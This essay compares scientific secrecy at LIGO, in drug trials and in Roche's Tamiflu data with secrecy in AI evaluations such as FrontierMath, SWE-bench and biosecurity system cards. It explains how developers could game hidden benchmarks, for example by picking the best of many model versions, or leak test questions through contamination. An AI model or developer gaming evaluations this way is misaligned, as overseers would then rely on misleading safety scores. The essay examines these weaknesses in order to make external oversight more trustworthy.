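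The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they did it. They shifted one detector's recording against the other's by more time than a gravitational wave needs to travel between the two sites, so any match had to be accidental. A hundred shifts produced no match as loud as the signal, which showed only that noise would produce one less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every multiple of five seconds, which was equivalent to 200,000 years of observation, and found five matches at least as loud, or one in 40,000 years. Because the event could have turned up in any of six categories, they multiplied the rate by six, which gave about one false alarm in 7,000 years.

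The collaborations also checked seismometers, microphones and other instruments for a local cause and found none. But in a presentation after the exercise, Hayama (2011) reported that, according to a separate search for short bursts, noise would produce such a signal once every 3.3 years. The threshold for that search was once every eight years, so the signal did not count as a detection.

The researchers spent six months writing a paper announcing "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves", and an independent committee reviewed it. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video link. The members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened the envelope and told them the signal was fake.

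The exercise also revealed a mistake by the people who planted the signal. Their software was out of date and contained two errors, which made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes and put the source in the wrong part of the sky. The analysts had correctly described the signal they received.

This was good evidence that the procedure could find a real signal of that kind, and that several hundred cautious people could agree on when to believe it. It did not measure how often the procedure works, because a procedure that missed half of such signals would still have an even chance of passing a test with one signal. The results of an earlier round were less clear. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) covers a period with two planted signals. One was of a type this search was not looking for, and the search did not flag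 it as significant. The other showed up, but an automatic check for ground vibration had marked the data as unreliable. The analysts thought they would probably have overruled the check and pursued the signal.

Kanner and Weinstein think the main benefit was to the analysts' judgment. Analysts who longed for a discovery had a reason to doubt this one, and those who thought the detectors too weak to find anything still had to examine it properly. When another chirp arrived on 14 September 2015, no blind injection team was active. Researchers got permission to check the secret channels anyway and found no injection. They reused the 2010 checklist and announced the first direct detection in February 2016.

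### Blinding, interim data and sealed notes

Medical researchers use similar secrecy in drug trials. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo (a dummy treatment). A patient who expects to recover may report feeling better sooner, and a doctor who knows the treatment may judge a borderline symptom differently. A separate person or office holds the list of who received which treatment, and the researchers normally see it only after collecting and checking the data.

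Many large trials also keep their interim results from the doctors and the sponsor. An independent committee looks at the figures while the trial is running and can stop it if the drug proves harmful or clearly effective. If early figures leaked, doctors might stop enrolling patients in a trial that seemed to be failing. Testing the results repeatedly also makes false positives more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test the results after each fifth of the data arrives, stopping as soon as they find an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Their chance of wrongly declaring success is about 14%, rather than the intended 5%. Committees therefore follow stopping rules set beforehand, which require stronger evidence at earlier checks.

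Scientists have also used temporary secrecy to protect their claim to an idea. In November 1772 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier left a sealed note with the Academy of Sciences in Paris. It recorded that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. The academy opened it the following May, and the date proved that he had known this in 1772. Scientists can now establish a date in the same way with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. But a sealed note does not prove that its author deposited only one, so an author could deposit ten conflicting predictions and later ask the academy to open the one that came true.

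### What Roche had published about Tamiflu

Oseltamivir is an influenza drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. Governments bought large stocks of it in case of a pandemic, hoping it would keep people out of hospital as well as shorten their illness.

Much of the published support for that hope came from a 2003 article in which Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, several of whom worked for Roche, pooled ten of the company's trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, 1.7% of those on placebo were hospitalized, compared with 0.7% of those on the drug. Chest complications that led to antibiotics fell from 10.3% to 4.6%. But only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in medical journals, so readers could not check the other eight. Independent reviewers later calculated that Roche had never published 60% of the patient data from its main treatment trials.

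These reviewers worked with Cochrane, a non-profit network that assesses medical evidence. An earlier Cochrane review had relied on the 2003 article. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that nobody at Cochrane had seen most of the trials behind that article. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered some of it if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but they refused.

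That December, Smith (2009), in *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*, defended the drug for Roche and complained that the new review might leave out the 2003 analysis. Roche also said that it would make "full study reports" available to researchers. When the BMJ, the British medical journal, later asked why it had not done so, Roche answered that it had given the reviewers 3,200 pages of "very detailed information". The BMJ objected that a full report usually has four or five parts. It also reported that the World Health Organization, which had encouraged governments to buy the drug, had lacked the full data.

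### Four years of requests

The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators about each trial. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, called them the most complete record of how a company planned and ran a trial and what it found. They described their failure to get the reports from Roche and argued that such reports should be public. In a reply published alongside, *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) gave the view of European drug regulators. They accepted that the old limits on access could not last, but wanted patients' privacy protected and warned that outsiders who reanalyse a trial can also be biased.

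The BMJ campaigned for Roche to release its full reports on Tamiflu, and in October 2012 the journal's editor wrote the company an open letter. The head of the Nordic Cochrane Centre responded by suggesting that European governments sue Roche, according to Fierce Pharma's *Roche responds to BMJ's letter, but fails to address question* (2012), published in November. Roche rejected the criticism of its transparency, but in 2013 it agreed to hand over the reports. The whole effort to obtain full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, took four years, according to *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*, the reviewers' report for a British public research funder.

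Clinical study reports are much more complete than journal articles. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how a German institute checked documents from 268 drug studies for complete information on 12 items, such as the main outcome, the side effects and how patients were assigned to treatments. The clinical study reports had complete information on 90% of these items, entries in trial registries on 51%, and journal articles on 46%. The three kinds of document did not all cover the same studies, so the comparison is rough, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

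The Tamiflu reports mattered most for assessing the drug's effect on pneumonia. They included the forms on which doctors recorded complications, which showed how each trial had decided that a patient had pneumonia. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found that none of the trials had defined it. Across the treatment trials in adults, the drug seemed to prevent about one case for every 100 people treated, but many of the recorded cases were based on what patients said, with no X-ray or other test. The reviewers found no significant effect in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

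Adults who took the drug began to feel better after 6.3 days on average instead of 7, or about 17 hours sooner. The 2003 article had reported that hospital admissions fell by one percentage point. The reviewers found a difference of 0.15 points, with a margin of uncertainty of nearly one point in either direction. They also estimated that the drug made one in 28 adults nauseous and one in 22 vomit.

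### Roche's reply

Roche's *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014) called the Cochrane review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate" and pointed out that 100 regulators had approved Tamiflu. Genentech (2014), Roche's American subsidiary, complained that the reviewers had used only 20 of 77 available trials, left out observational studies (which follow patients in ordinary care), and ignored data on individual patients.

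The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers had limited themselves to randomised trials that compared the drug with a placebo. On the second, Chris Del Mar, one of the reviewers, told Outsourcing-Pharma (*Tamiflu spat*, 2014) that observational data should not override randomised trials. This is the usual ranking of evidence, but the trials enrolled mostly people with mild illness, so they provided little evidence about whether the drug prevents deaths. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* later concluded that observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients given the drug, and recommended it for people in hospital with influenza. Del Mar partly conceded the third complaint. He denied that the reviewers had asked for individual patient data, but said that they hoped to analyse such data when they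 had the time and money.

The disagreement about hospital admissions also continued. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, with funding that came from Roche, analysed individual patient data and again reported admissions of 1.7% on placebo and 0.6% on the drug. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza, as the 2003 article had done, while the Cochrane reviewers counted everyone who entered a trial. Both approaches are defensible, because a drug against influenza can't be expected to help people who don't have it, but doctors often have to prescribe before they know who does. The reviewers also suspected that the drug affected the antibody test used to confirm infection, which would make the two groups of confirmed patients hard to compare.

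Releasing the reports therefore did not settle whether Tamiflu keeps people out of hospital, but it let outsiders find out why the two sides disagreed, which they could not have done from the 2003 article. *Neuraminidase Inhibitor Therapy of Influenza Virus Infections*, a summary for doctors, reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed with the review, and the agency kept recommending the drug.

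Governments had spent their money long before this. According to *Lack of transparency in clinical trials*, Colombia bought more than a million doses in 2009 for about $16 million, and most expired unused. Governments buy such stock as insurance, so leaving it unused does not prove that the purchase was foolish, but the buyers could not judge how much protection they were getting.

### Why researchers register trials in advance

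Roche's unpublished trials left readers with part of the evidence and no way of knowing how the rest would change it. The same thing can happen within one trial. Suppose researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, such as fever, cough and days off work, and the drug affects none of them. At the 5% significance level, each outcome has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing. The chance that at least one shows a false effect is

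1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If researchers measure several outcomes and publish only the favorable one, their article can look exactly like an honest report of a trial with one outcome. Every number may be correct. Readers cannot tell the two apart without knowing how many outcomes the researchers measured.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. Suppose a reader thinks a drug is equally likely to work or do nothing. If the researchers named a single outcome in advance, and a working drug would produce a significant result 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, then a significant result is 16 times as likely if the drug works. The reader should be about 94% confident that it does. If the researchers instead chose the best of 20 outcomes, a useless drug would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. Even if a working drug always produced one, the reader's confidence should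 rise from 50% to no more than 61%.

The LIGO analysts faced the same problem, and they could correct for it by multiplying their false-alarm rate by six because they knew how many categories they had searched. Trial registration is meant to give outsiders the equivalent number. Researchers enter the trial in a public database before enrolling the first patient, along with the outcome by which they will judge it. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered beforehand. Registration also closes the loophole in sealed notes, since anyone can count the entries and ask what happened to the trials that never produced a result.

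There is some evidence that trial registration changed what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. Other things also changed over those years, including the treatments comparison groups received, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also doesn't require anyone to share the underlying data. Naudet points out in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that sharing data is normal in physics and space science but still not in most of medicine, and that many journals ask only for a data-sharing plan, which may say that no data will be shared.

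### Four questions about a secret

Four questions separate the secrecy that helped LIGO from the secrecy that hurt Tamiflu's buyers.

| Secret | From whom is it kept? | When does it end? | Who decides to end it? | Does the keeper gain if the result looks good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO's planted signal | The analysts | When the searches are complete | Everyone, by a rule agreed beforehand | No, the envelope exposes a fake however convincing it was |
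| Interim trial results | Doctors, patients and usually the sponsor | When the trial ends or reaches a stopping limit | An independent committee, under written rules | The committee should not |
| A sealed note | Rivals | When the author asks, as a rule | The author | Yes, in reputation |
| Roche's study reports | Doctors, other researchers and the public | No fixed date | Roche, under pressure | Yes, in sales |

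The most important question is who the information is kept from. LIGO and the designers of blinded trials keep it from the people whose hopes might distort the result, and later show it to the people who need to check the work. With Tamiflu, the company that stood to gain most from a good result knew much more about the trials than the people who needed to check them. It also matters whether the secrecy has a fixed end date. At LIGO, Jay Marx would have opened his envelope whatever the vote had been. When the date is fixed, people can't wait to see whether the result is flattering before deciding whether to reveal it.

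Scientists sometimes keep data secret to get ahead of rivals. Merton's *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (1970) returned to the subject after James Watson published *The Double Helix*, his 1968 memoir of the race to find the structure of DNA. Watson and Francis Crick had used some of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray results without her knowledge, and they worried that the American chemist Linus Pauling would find the structure first. Researchers in such a race keep data from the people best able to check it, decide for themselves when to stop, and gain fame if they win. Ian Mitroff, who interviewed scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks, argued in 1974 that secrecy was one of several "counter-norms" that scientists follow alongside Merton's norms. LIGO kept its 2015 detection from the public for five months while its members checked and wrote up the result. But scientists usually have to publish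 to get credit, and rivals can then try to repeat the work, whereas a drug company can sell a drug for years without publishing all its trials.

Commercial secrecy can also be defended on the grounds that regulators saw evidence on Tamiflu that doctors did not, and that a company has a duty to protect its patients' medical records. Those reasons would justify removing identifying details from a study report, but not withholding the report's definition of pneumonia.

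For AI developers, the answers to these questions are mixed. Keeping test questions out of a model's training data resembles blinding if the developer publishes the scores and eventually lets someone check the questions. Google's delay over Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted weeks instead of years, but it looks more like the Tamiflu case because Google kept the results from the public, set no firm date for releasing them, and had a commercial interest in how they looked. Trade-secret claims are harder to classify because some of the details a safety reviewer needs could also benefit a rival. To make its secrecy more like LIGO's, a developer could list its planned tests before running them and set a date for publishing every result.

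## Hidden test questions: FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for comparing AI models. Its makers kept most of the questions private to prevent contamination. But OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, had paid for and owned the problems, and had most of the solutions.

FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, and a high score does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. But it raises the same confidentiality problem as a safety evaluation, because publishing the questions would spoil the test and hiding them prevents outsiders from checking it. Ability tests also inform decisions about safety. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

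### What the agreement kept secret

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of test problems contributed by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than 2% of them. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by an Epoch contractor, contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editing tools, to prevent leaks. The contractor believed that most contributors expected the questions to stay with Epoch.

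Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model along with a FrontierMath score. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see them until January 2025, after the contractor's post. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributors had told Carina Hong,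 a mathematician, that they had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

In reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But by Epoch's own account, it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and it had not done so consistently.

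Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, went further than the verbal agreement and wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all".

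The difference matters because a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any given problem, and tests them all on 180 problems. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score about 31%, and the company could announce that result. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, would allow this. There is no evidence that OpenAI did it. McAleese's statement rules it out for o3, but outsiders had only the company's word for that.

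The main safeguard was to be the held-out set of 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the others, the gap would raise suspicion. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but at about the same time Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified OpenAI's score, although he personally believed the score.

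### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December that o3 solved just over 25% of the problems. The released model scored about 10% in Epoch's test, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates to 18 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* (BusinessGhana) reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, in line with Epoch's, but that the company drew attention to the higher one.

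Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three: OpenAI might have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in stages), more computing power for each problem, or different problems, since it tested o3 on 180 and Epoch used 290. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on them.

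A better explanation is that OpenAI and Epoch tested different models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a version of o3 on its own puzzles before release, said the public o3 was "a different model" and that all its computing settings were smaller. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI could have disclosed all of this alongside both scores without revealing any test questions.

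Epoch has since compared how OpenAI's models perform on problems whose solutions the company has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. By the time of GPT-5.4, in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a later set at research level, along with their solutions. These figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

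| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems in the middle column. On Tier 4 they did worse, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. This is fairly good evidence against heavy contamination. But with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the comparison could miss a modest advantage. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier. Epoch could check this by making the same comparison for models from rival developers, who never received any of the solutions.

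### Errors that outsiders could not find

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of those errors may have been too small to affect a score, but the total is six times the original estimate.

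The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The original scores were therefore mostly reliable for comparing models, but they understated how good the models were. In a test for dangerous abilities, understating a model's score is worse than overstating it, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

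Outsiders had little chance of discovering the faults, because Epoch had published only 12 of the 350 problems and finding a mistake in any of them takes an expert. In January 2026, Epoch corrected a misstatement in one of the 12. It described its public problems in the easier tiers as illustrative, and a random sample would have helped more. If 42% of all the problems were faulty, a random dozen would contain five faulty ones on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about one in 700.

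Even when a hidden question is sound, readers cannot tell what a model had to do to answer it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by someone who had looked into the problems, points out that a rise from 30% to 60% might mean much better reasoning, or only that a model had solved more of the problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple. Epoch found an example when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no other model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

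In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had changed from 87.8% to 78%, and then to 83%. These percentages fit the 41 private problems in Tier 4, so Fable 5.1 had gone from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34, while Astra had missed one. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Outsiders could not run the test themselves to check which score was right.

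### A public test with faults of its own

Publishing the questions has not guaranteed a sound test either. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model has to fix a bug, and a program then tests the fix. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 from 1,699 candidate tasks, each reviewed by three software engineers.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and explained its decision in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the 362 tasks outside the audit. OpenAI also found contamination, since every leading model it tried could reproduce original fixes written by human programmers. It recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench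 Pro, but by July it had estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

So making questions public does not ensure that anyone finds the errors quickly. But once OpenAI has criticised public tasks, any programmer can open them and decide whether the criticisms are fair. Readers cannot check Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath this way and have to take them on trust.

### The mutual privacy problem

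Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give a formal description of the conflict between a developer and an outside evaluator. Call the developer M and the evaluator E. Let P be what a party wants to hide from the other, and R what it needs to get from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅.

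The symbol ∩ means the items two lists share, and ≠ ∅ means there is at least one. In words, the developer and the evaluator are each hiding something the other needs.

An evaluator who wants to rule out contamination needs to search the model's training data, which the developer treats as a trade secret. The developer wants to monitor what the evaluator sends to the model, to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, but that would expose the test questions.

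One objection is that developers can help if they know what the evaluator is doing. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that benefit by giving evaluators more access and information, which would also preserve the evaluators' independence. This seems right for a fixed set of questions, but less convincing for tests that depend on elicitation, where the developer's staff often know best how to get good performance out of the model.

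In practice the developer has the stronger position, because evaluators usually reach a model through the developer's own servers, which receive every question. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether they logged and kept outside evaluators' exchanges with a model before release. Neither OpenAI nor the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose the answer that it kept nothing. OpenAI said evaluators could request "zero data retention", but that this was not always technically possible for new models. Zhipu said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep the records. The question did not apply to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had commissioned no outside tests before release.

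Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify a promise of zero retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzle test, therefore tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and never sent its fully hidden set to OpenAI's servers. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.2, so Epoch ran it on a different company's servers, and DeepSeek never received the questions. Those servers failed so often that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems. Developers that keep their models secret cannot offer this option.

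### Private questions with a public design

The simplest remedy is to keep a test's content private and publish its design. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes this. It defines the content as the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design as what the test is meant to measure, with the evidence that it does so.

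Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a precedent. Its publisher keeps current questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Outside specialists also monitor how the questions perform. Truong and colleagues think AI tests need stricter secrecy because a developer's servers receive the full text of every question, whereas a student remembers only a few.

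Epoch already publishes much of FrontierMath's design, including the instructions to the model, the code that runs the test, the limit on how much the model may write, and the sample problems. From these, outsiders can tell what kind of task the models faced and whether Epoch tested them all under the same conditions. They still have to trust that the hidden problems resemble the samples and that the answers are right, and that trust was misplaced for 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Independent mathematicians could reduce the need for trust by checking a random selection of the private problems and publishing the error rate.

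### A published hash

Publishing a hash is one way to make a cryptographic commitment, the modern form of a sealed note. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, 64 characters long in one common version. The same file always produces the same code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

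An evaluator would write the full protocol in a file, including the questions, the scoring and the danger threshold, and add a long random number. It would publish the file's hash before running the test. Once the questions no longer needed protection, it would publish the file, and anyone could recompute the hash to check that it matched. The random number stops readers from working out the contents by hashing guesses. In the water-company example, the danger threshold must be a whole number from 0 to 40, so if the evaluator published a hash of the threshold alone, a reader could hash all 41 possibilities and find the right one.

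A matching hash proves that the protocol existed in that form when the hash was published. Outsiders must still trust that the evaluator followed the protocol and that the questions were sound. If Epoch had published a hash of FrontierMath in November 2024, the hashed file would have contained all the errors. As with sealed notes, a public register would also have to list every hash, so that the evaluator could not reveal only the most flattering file. If the evaluator hashed each question separately, outsiders could choose a few at random for it to reveal and check those, while the rest stayed secret.

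Software publishers routinely post hashes so that users can check their downloads. Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a different use, in which an evaluator publishes hashes of the correct answers to dangerous questions so that others can score a model without having the answer key. This is risky if the answers are easy to guess, because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Many of FrontierMath's answers are whole numbers, and a computer that checks ten billion hashes a second could try every 12-digit number in under two minutes.

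### Computation that neither side can read

A developer can read the questions as they arrive at its servers, even with a public design or a hash. Sealed computation is meant to prevent this by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

The two sides agree on a program to run the test. The chip loads the program and issues a signed certificate that identifies it. After both sides check the certificate, the developer sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as the score.

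If the two sides publish the certificate along with hashes of the model and the questions, an outsider can confirm that the agreed program produced this score from those inputs. The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has found a way to break into the enclave. The outsider also needs proof that the tested model is the one on sale, because developers can use the phrase "same version" loosely. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version it tested, then explained that it had tested an earlier version and confirmed the automated results on the final one.

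Sealing a test could also make its faults harder to find. Epoch learned of GPT-5.4 Pro's shortcut by examining how the model had solved the problem, and could not have found it from the score alone. The two sides could agree to let the evaluator read the transcripts, but a developer might object that these reveal how its model works.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial, by Andrew Trask and colleagues in 2024, that used secure enclaves to protect both sides in an evaluation. The trial covered only benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture (its internal structure) but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). It shows that sealed tests are possible for fixed lists of questions, but it is weak evidence on whether they would work for weeks of open-ended probing by human experts. A less technical option is a neutral intermediary that sees everything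 and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control over the test, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.

Some tests avoid the problem because there is no answer key to hide. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 open mathematical problems. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late October 2026, mathematicians or AI models had solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch AI links to the proofs and transcripts from its own attempts where these are public. An outsider checking a proof has to trust only that someone translated the problem into Lean accurately, and Epoch AI admits that the translations may contain mistakes. Few tests for dangerous abilities could be this public, because a successful answer would often be dangerous to publish.

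## Biological weapons tests in published system cards

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the answer keys can also serve as instructions. Developers still publish a good deal about these tests, but their system cards also leave out much information that is not hazardous.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

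The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, has proposed rules on what to publish. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a biological test by who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, the general field of biology, the broad method, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, the backgrounds of human participants, the main findings and the study's limitations |
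| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, selected researchers, other developers | Full descriptions of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk | Specific weaknesses of a particular model, training data, private question sets |

Under the Forum's precautionary rule, developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an "attention hazard", in which publicity gives someone a dangerous idea. They can share a Tier 3 weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

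This rule is sensible for a working method of attack. Applied to everything, it ignores the risk that a faulty test will reassure people because nobody outside could find the fault. The Forum's reasons also go beyond attackers, since it puts custom-made tests in Tier 2 partly because they are proprietary.

The tier can also depend on the result. The Forum says that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. Readers who know that a developer follows this rule should treat a sudden loss of detail as a sign of worse results, much as they would a missing report. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An attacker then has less to exploit, and outsiders need the detail to check the claim.

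### Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

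The case for Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the evidence about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in a card three weeks earlier. The table covers four of the tests in that card. The last row describes a test that Anthropic also used on Mythos 5.1, with details from its July card for Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Items and attempts | Human comparison | Elicitation | Who scored it | Line set for concern |
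|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Two tasks; attempts not stated | None given | An earlier version without safeguards, for several scores | Left to earlier cards | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | Left to earlier cards | Experts averaged 0.221 | As above | Left to earlier cards | The experts' average |
| Expert sessions | Three chemists; biologists not counted in the text | None without the model | An earlier version without safeguards, with web search and research tools | The experts who took part | None, though there was a fixed 0–4 scale |
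| Planning exercise | Five teams, one task, 16 hours | Specialists against generalists, all using the model | As above | Independent experts | None given |
| RNA design | Eight attempts per model | 57 skilled participants | Two hours and a million tokens (pieces of text) | Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company | The 75th percentile of participants, then the best participant |

The missing details matter little for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks, where the 0.81 was just over the cutoff, and 0.58 on the virology questions, far above the experts' score. Anthropic acknowledges it is hard to be sure whether the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but treats it as if it does and applies the matching safeguards. The decision would be the same even if the 0.81 was a lucky result from two or three attempts.

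Anthropic also discloses in the card that it had updated the software for running the virology questions, which come from the nonprofit SecureBio and a partner. Under the old software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and an earlier model, Mythos 5, scored 0.56. Under the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so the update reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider such differences meaningful, and the margin of error supports this view. It is about five percentage points either way for the published version of the test, which has 322 questions.

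In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because the ordinary model tended to refuse. The second statement is more likely to be right because it is more specific, but a reader who stopped at the summary would have the wrong idea of what Anthropic tested.

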